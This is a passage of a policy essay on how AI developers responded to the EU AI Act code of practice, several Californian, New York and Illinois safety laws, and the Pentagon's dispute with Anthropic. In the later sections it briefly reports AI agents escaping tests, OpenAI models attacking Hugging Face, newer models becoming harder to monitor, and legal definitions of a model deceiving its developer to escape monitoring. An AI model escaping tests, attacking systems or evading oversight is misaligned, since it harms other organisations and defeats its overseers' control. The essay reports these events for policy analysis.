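American authors had sued Meta for using pirated copies of their books, and French publishers and authors' groups sued it in Paris in March 2025. Signing the copyright chapter meant promising to avoid pirate sites and respect copyright owners' opt-outs, which could have been awkward in court even though the promise covered only future conduct. That is a plausible reason for Meta to reject the copyright chapter, but it doesn't explain why Meta also refused to sign the safety chapter.

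#### Conflict with Brussels

By July 2025 Meta had been in dispute with the Commission for years, and had been fined €200 million under the Digital Markets Act three months earlier. It may have expected that anything it gave officials would be used in other cases. The relationship has not improved much since. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes the Commission's decision that Meta risked irreparably harming competition by banning rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then charging them fees. The Commission ordered Meta to restore the previous terms for up to three years while the investigation continues.

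But Meta does not refuse every voluntary arrangement. It accepted the EU's code on labelling AI-made content, which had more than 180 signatories by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also agreed to report to Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, on its Muse agent. Meta seems to decide case by case, and probably finds labelling much easier to accept than outside scrutiny of its most advanced models.

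#### Washington

In January 2025 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments that were going after American companies. A company that expects diplomatic help has less reason to fear the Commission or try to win its trust.

But OpenAI also had good relations with the White House, and it still signed the code. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stood beside Trump that same month to announce a huge investment in data centres. Support from Washington could have made refusal safer for Meta, but it doesn't explain why Meta wanted to refuse.

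#### Founder control

Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so other investors can't force him to adopt a more cautious policy. This helps explain why Meta could accept the bad publicity and the lost legal benefits. But Google's founders also hold a majority of votes, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Founder control lets a company follow its leader's views, which differ from company to company.

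#### The most likely explanation

Meta probably refused because it wanted looser rules and thought it would achieve more by opposing the code in public than by joining the taskforce. Kaplan's statement supported a campaign to delay the AI Act, and that campaign later succeeded in part. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties of model providers went ahead on schedule.

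Meta's refusal is a problem for the simplest political explanation. Meta is heavily exposed to regulation and clearly wants to shape it, so it should have been among the companies keenest to show that they took safety seriously. But a company that wants weaker rules needs less credibility on safety, and Meta could let business allies argue about cost and innovation. Wanting to shape policy seems to make companies more responsive to safety criticism mainly when they ask officials to rely on their judgement about risk.

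This account is an inference, because no document shows what Zuckerberg and his advisers said to each other. A leaked memo about Llama and product liability could show that it is wrong.

### xAI's signature and xAI's record

xAI signed the safety chapter three weeks after a release that drew strong criticism from other AI researchers. On 9 July 2025 it launched Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. xAI had also missed its own deadline in May for a final version of its safety framework.

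On 20 August xAI published both the framework and a report on Grok 4. It may have been responding to its critics, since the documents supplied what they had said was missing. It also had other reasons to publish them, because the AI Act's duties had begun on 2 August and a company that signs the safety chapter has to adopt a framework. Nobody outside xAI can say whether the criticism, the law or the signature mattered most.

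Signing was an easy way for xAI to gain some credibility on safety. The company already faced the Act's duties on systemic risk, could choose its own risk limits, and would send most of what it had to submit only to the AI Office. A careless company could have signed on the same terms, at least until officials started to check. Three civil society groups made a related point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026.

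According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

In January 2026, five months after the framework's publication, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, appeared there. Help Net Security notes that the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act.

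The investigation does not show that xAI broke the code. Sexual images of real people are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, although a company could identify them as a wider threat to fundamental rights. xAI could have followed its framework on biological weapons and cyberattacks and still released a tool that people used to humiliate others. Its signature is therefore weak evidence of how it handles criticism outside those four risks.

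The images also prompted a more specific law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to xAI regardless of which chapters of the code it signed.

### Meta's Muse models under the AI Act

Meta has released increasingly capable models since it refused the code. By September 2026 it had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, and in October it was also undecided about the model's successor, Muse Wonder. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, but it released the model without publishing benchmark results.

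The same article claims that Meta's decision on the weights will determine what it owes under the Act. That is true only of models without systemic risk:

| | Weights public under a genuinely free licence | Weights private |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | Copyright policy and summary of training content | All of Article 53 |
| Systemic risk | All of Articles 53 and 55 | All of Articles 53 and 55 |

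If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, its training almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations. The Act would then presume that it poses systemic risk, and publishing the weights would not relieve Meta of any of these duties.

Meta could benefit from the exemption with its smaller models. It has published the weights of one with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. The model would reach the threshold after

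10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

That is probably more text than Meta used. The estimate is rough, partly because Meta derived this model from a larger one, and some of the computing used to train the larger model might count too.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. An article on Mondaq, which republishes legal briefings, gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

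The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. She wrote about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

One of the two sets of requests concerned safety, including how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Asking what companies do with the recommendations is close to asking whether they respond to criticism.

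The other set of formal requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that the Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received its information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not name, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

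Her accounts of the safety requests differ slightly. In August she said the requests had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. In November she said they had gone to all the main AI companies and all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. If the later account is right, Google, Meta and xAI probably received requests too, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

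### Have non-signatories faced closer scrutiny?

Two companies that signed the whole code have so far faced the most visible scrutiny. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

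Both companies had signed the code and had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

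Borak lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a developer whose models had been involved in hacking incidents, but the Commission did not announce any further questions to Meta in November. Meta's incidents may have been less serious, or officials may have questioned it in private. There is no public sign that refusing the code has brought Meta's AI models closer scrutiny.

The Commission's warning could still prove accurate. Enforcement has barely begun, and most of the Commission's contact with companies is confidential. The copyright requests suggest that officials pursue companies that fail to cooperate, but officials judged cooperation by whether a company had published its summary and answered questions, so a company could have received or avoided a request whether or not it had signed the code.

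Openness may bring a company more questions at first. Suppose Northlake and a less careful rival each have five incidents. Northlake reports all five, but the rival notices only one. The AI Office will have more to ask Northlake about, although the rival is more dangerous. Regulators can correct for this only if they can discover incidents without relying on the companies, for example through the whistleblower and complaint tools that the AI Office has launched.

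Talking openly about danger has not won the companies much trust from Virkkunen either. Asked about industry warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, she said such statements might be part of the companies' marketing. According to Rhein-Zeitung, she thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Keeping their systems off the market would cost Anthropic and OpenAI far more than signing a code.

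## California and other states: opposing, amending and endorsing safety laws

By July 2025 the European code was final, and companies could only accept or refuse it. In California they could seek changes to the bills, and their letters show what they asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. On 9 September 2026 he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent assessment of AI models.

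| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it before the final vote | Endorsed both in August |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Proposed another route to compliance, then welcomed the law after Newsom signed it | Endorsed both on the day Newsom signed them |
| Google | Sent a letter of concern | No known public position | No known public position |
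| Meta | Sent a letter of concern | Did not oppose it in public | No known public position |
| xAI | Musk backed it personally | No known public position | No known public position |

A company can stay silent while its trade group opposes a bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that two trade groups opposed SB 53 and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. One of the three was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

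Musk's support for SB 1047 doesn't fit the political explanation well. In August 2024 he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. It was the strictest of the four and would have applied to xAI. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, so conviction is a plausible reason, and supporting the bill took only a post.

### What Anthropic's reputation bought

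State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, much like a safety framework. The protocol would have had to include enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol fell short, even before any harm occurred.

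Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, ThePrint reported. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Longterm Wiki.

In a letter to a committee chair on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed a long list of specific amendments and said it would support the bill if legislators made all of them, but not as it stood. It argued largely from its own safety work. It had written the industry's first safety framework and spent months refining it, but still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. Anthropic concluded that the state should not prescribe standards while companies were still learning what worked. OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks, but neither used its experience to negotiate over the bill in this way.

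The letter is also a useful yardstick for SB 53, which Wiener introduced the following year.

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Agreed, but another agency took over some of its powers | Agreed |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly, since audits and a duty of "reasonable care" remained | Agreed |
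| Before any harm occurs, the state acts only on missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly, since the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill | Largely agreed |
| The quality of a company's plan affects its liability for a catastrophe | Agreed | Left out |
| Companies have 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Refused | Agreed, except that they have 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
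| Cloud providers do not have to check who their customers are | Refused | Agreed |
| Whistleblower protection is narrower and excludes contractors | Refused | Agreed |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Wiener had made several concessions without winning an endorsement, which was consistent with Anthropic's warning in its July letter that it might not support a bill containing only some of its amendments.

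Zeff (2024) reports in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Among opponents, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

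Some people worried about AI risk disliked Anthropic's proposals for a different reason. One commenter on an online forum asked for evidence that the company had really written the July letter, and was particularly concerned by its central idea, that the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of judging their precautions in advance. One comment is weak evidence of what safety advocates thought, but the objection is serious. If Northlake were worth $20 billion and its model caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay at most a fifth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

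Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic's credibility had helped it change the bill's text, but the company had not raised Newsom's objection.

SB 53 gave Anthropic much more of what it wanted, but the law relies mainly on transparency and leaves out liability, which the July letter had called the core of the proposal. Anthropic endorsed it a year after warning, in August 2024, that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

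Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the change. Trade groups had asked for many of the same things, and the veto gave Wiener a strong reason to write a milder bill. Newsom also convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report, which recommended transparency.

### OpenAI's attempt to use its European signature

Wiener took SB 53 directly to the large AI companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). His office presented the bill as a way to write into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so that every large developer would have to meet them (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

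The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators answered the opposition by:

- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
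- limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- letting companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last of these changes. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

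OpenAI tried to replace the bill's requirements with ones it had already accepted elsewhere. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August to propose that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). OpenAI had just signed the code, and it had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate its models for risks to national security.

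The proposal would have changed what the public could learn. Under the EU code, most safety documents go only to the AI Office, while SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks. An agreement with CAISI need not require a company to publish its framework or protect whistleblowers. OpenAI wanted signing alone to count as compliance, so Northlake could have complied with Californian law by signing the code, before it had tested anything.

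Lehane reasonably pointed out that federal agencies can run tests that need classified information, which a state can't do, and that overlapping rules cost small companies more than large ones. But SB 53 already exempted most small companies from its main duties. The plan would also have favoured OpenAI over Meta and perhaps xAI, neither of which had signed the whole code.

Newsom signed SB 53 with only a much narrower version of the idea. The state's Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal rules, but not the EU code, in place of California's rules on incident reporting. OpenAI then welcomed the law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

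The letter suggests another possible reason OpenAI signed the code so quickly. A company gains more from signing if it expects to cite its signature to governments outside the EU. But OpenAI might have thought of this use only after deciding to sign.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it if they have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could comply by explaining that it uses no outside assessors.

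Suppose Northlake, answering its critics, promises three weeks of testing before its engineers can use a new model. The next model is late, and after one week of tests the engineers ask for it. Northlake can respond in several ways:

- It can wait two more weeks, and comply.
- It can hand over the model anyway, and violate the law by breaking its own framework.
- It can hand over the model and announce that it followed the framework, which adds a second violation for making a false statement.
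- It can change the framework to require only one week.

Northlake can legally choose the last option, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Critics might therefore see the change only after the engineers had started using the model, though they would at least have a written justification to dispute.

The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If Northlake had promised only "appropriate testing", it could have given the engineers the model after a week without breaking its promise. A company that mainly wants credit from its critics would make the specific promise, while one that mainly fears the attorney general would make the vague one. The risk of penalties can therefore make a company's documents less informative, even though the wish to influence policy encourages it to be more specific.

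An exemption also covers false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but it doesn't cover a company's failure to follow its framework.

### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released the model without safeguards the framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

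OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and the company had therefore complied with the law. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intention in the safety report it published with the model.

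The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defence. It argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on approximate ones.

Nathan Calvin of Encode read the framework and said he found nothing ambiguous in it. Encode is an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed it during the debate over the bill. The subpoena gives Calvin a reason to be hostile, but anyone can check his claim against the published text.

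The accusation is unproven. California's attorney general could settle the dispute by deciding whether the framework required the safeguards for this model. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI responded by explaining what its promise meant, without changing the model or conceding the point. If SB 53 did not exist, the company might have found it easier to admit a mistake and correct the framework. Under the law, an admission could become evidence against it. A legal duty can therefore make a company less willing to concede a critic's point in public.

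### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did not trigger any disclosure rule under SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that kills or injures someone
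- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

An AI agent can break into another company's computers without doing any of these things. This gap exists partly because the 2025 amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, a change legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

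OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack anyway. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen security throughout development and monitor those models for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

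The request was a change of position for OpenAI. On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had warned states against "policy creep" and told them to keep to a few common elements. Five weeks later, OpenAI wanted California to go beyond those elements. Criticism may have contributed, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause.

The request could also help OpenAI commercially. It had already begun paying for stronger monitoring, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the same duties would burden smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from their competition. He thought the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had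 said in 2025, when it was arguing against state rules, that such duties would burden smaller developers more.

Either motive would lead OpenAI to make the same request, but a company trying to burden small rivals would want the rules to apply to them. OpenAI has since asked for federal safety rules that cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups, so it is less likely to be seeking protection from newcomers. The rules could still burden a competitor near the frontier, such as xAI.

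### SB 813 and AB 1405

The laws of September 2026 addressed the audits that legislators had removed from SB 53. But the first version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and a group of lawyers who represent consumers opposed it.

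By July 2026 the bill no longer included the immunity. It would instead have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, and tech trade associations opposed that too, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The milder final version sets up a voluntary scheme in which an existing agency will approve independent organisations to assess models, according to Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

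Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them a few hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The legislature had already passed both bills by then, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor. Neither company took on a duty to submit a model to anyone.

OpenAI was fairly open about its change of mind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company endorsed four Californian bills and acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of them. It attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities and said it would still prefer a federal system of assessments. The same post lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but OpenAI supported it only after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company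 lobbied against the bill in 2025, and Calvin called OpenAI's description of its support "a little funny".

Independence may be the hardest thing for the new scheme to secure. When the nonprofit METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied this access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. An assessor that needs this much help from a company can't easily work without its goodwill, though METR may still have done an excellent job. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said on a panel that Keith covered that legislators there also worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

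### What companies obtained in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to the Californian law and greatly reduced its penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law and called for federal legislation.

They obtained a similar but not identical law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, a deadline that Anthropic said in 2024 was more likely to distract than to help. Anthropic accepted it in New York, perhaps because it thought a second state law mattered more than a longer deadline.

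Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent auditors to check some of what companies disclose. OpenAI backed the bill and has supported independent audits in a Massachusetts proposal. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts their common core. In July he described that core as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

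This gave OpenAI a reason to accept a stricter rule in one state as long as the laws stayed compatible, but also a reason to resist extra provisions, which Lehane described as concessions needed to win votes. He said states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts.

### xAI goes to court

xAI has responded to state laws by challenging them in court. At the end of December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. It had declined to sign the European code's copyright and transparency chapters five months earlier, so it has been fairly consistent in resisting disclosure about how it builds its models.

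The company also sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The federal Justice Department challenged the act in court too. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

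The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and legislators had postponed it in 2025.

Suing has a clear advantage for a company with little credibility on safety, because a judge can strike down a law on free-speech grounds without believing anything the company says about the risks of its models. Such a company has a reason to fight laws that regulate it, and it needs an alternative to suing only if it expects to lose in court or wants something from legislators. But neither of xAI's suits concerned SB 53, so they are weak evidence of how xAI responds to criticism of its safety testing.

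### Conviction, a weaker bill or a national template?

An AI company might endorse a safety law because it believes in it, because the alternative is stricter, or because it wants Congress to copy the law. Northlake's motive would be easiest to identify if it faced several kinds of bill:

| Kind of bill | If Northlake believes in safety rules | If it wants the weakest rules | If it wants a national template |
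|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, and compatible with other states' laws | Endorses it as a start | Endorses it to avoid something worse | Endorses it |
| Strict, and compatible | Endorses it | Opposes it | Endorses it |
| Mild, and incompatible | Probably wants more | Endorses it | Opposes it |
| Strict, and incompatible | Endorses it if the rules are good | Opposes it | Opposes it |

SB 53 belongs in the first row because all three motives lead to an endorsement. Anthropic's support is therefore poor evidence of conviction, even though it endorsed the bill before the vote and the trade associations opposed it. Positions on other bills are better evidence.

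OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois belongs in the second row and counts against the idea that it always wants the weakest rules. But in April 2026 it testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law, so supporting it is consistent both with wanting less liability and with wanting federal rules to replace state ones. The template motive is the best documented, since Lehane has described it repeatedly. It explains OpenAI's conduct in 2026 better than its opposition to SB 1047, because there were no similar state laws at the time for that bill to conflict with.

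Anthropic also wanted a template, and said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones but that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 53 could go further, and that he had worried the earlier bill's tests would be too rigid and soon out of date.

The best evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction is that it later asked for the kind of government power it had once resisted. In 2024 it wanted to restrict what the state could do before any harm occurred. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Anthropic had said in its August 2024 letter, when it stood to gain from weaker rules, that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or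 three years, once best practices were better established. Because its position changed roughly when it had suggested it might, the change looks less like opportunism by a company that had grown rich enough to afford the tests.

Anthropic may have acted from both conviction and self-interest, and its endorsement of SB 813 doesn't show how much each mattered, because the scheme is voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations. After that, any of the five developers can submit its most capable model for assessment. Doing so before a law requires it would be better evidence of a company's motives than any of these endorsements.

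## Washington: when officials do and do not reward a safety reputation

Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it rewrite a bill in California. In Washington, the same reputation has helped or hurt the company depending on who held office, because a company that is credible to some officials may not be credible to others. It can spend years convincing officials that it is careful, and then an election can replace them with people who see that care as an obstacle or a sales pitch.

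### From safety promises to "fear-mongering"

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft discussed the risks of AI with Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. On 21 July President Joe Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from those four companies, as well as Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of labelling AI-made content. xAI was not among the seven companies, but Musk had announced it only nine days earlier.

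The companies gave up little by making these promises, whether or not they later kept them, and they gained a public endorsement from the president. They may not have earned that endorsement through safety, though, because the White House had good reason to invite the companies with the most capable models regardless of their safety records.

By October 2025, the Trump administration was in office. That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later that the company agreed with the administration on much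 of its AI policy, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies.

Anthropic had given similar warnings in 2023. Biden's officials were already considering safety rules, so the warnings supported what they wanted to do. Sacks wanted as few rules as possible, so he had reason to discount warnings from a company whose aims were far from his own.

A company can't know who will hold office in five years. Suppose Northlake's reputation for caution is worth €40 million under officials who value it and costs €60 million under officials who resent it. If p is the chance that friendly officials hold office, the reputation's expected value in millions of euros is

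40p − 60(1 − p)

Northlake's expected gain from being cautious is positive only if p is above 60%. At even odds, it expects to lose €10 million. But if customers and staff also value its caution, and this is worth €15 million whoever governs, it expects to gain €5 million. A company might therefore keep its safety commitments under a hostile administration because its customers and staff value them.

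### The Pentagon dispute

Sacks objected to what Anthropic said. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to what the company refused to do.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon began well, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

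#### What each side said

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He did not rule out such weapons in the future, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

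The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. A senior official told CNN that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

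Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company told customers that the label applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

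Within a week of reassuring its customers, Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The reassurance and the evidence could both be accurate, because nervous customers might leave even if the label didn't apply to them. But Anthropic had reason to play down the harm when talking to customers and to stress it to judges.

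#### How the dispute stands

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Ruling | The label was unlawful | The label was lawful, by two votes to one |
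| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To make a public example of a company that had criticised the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |

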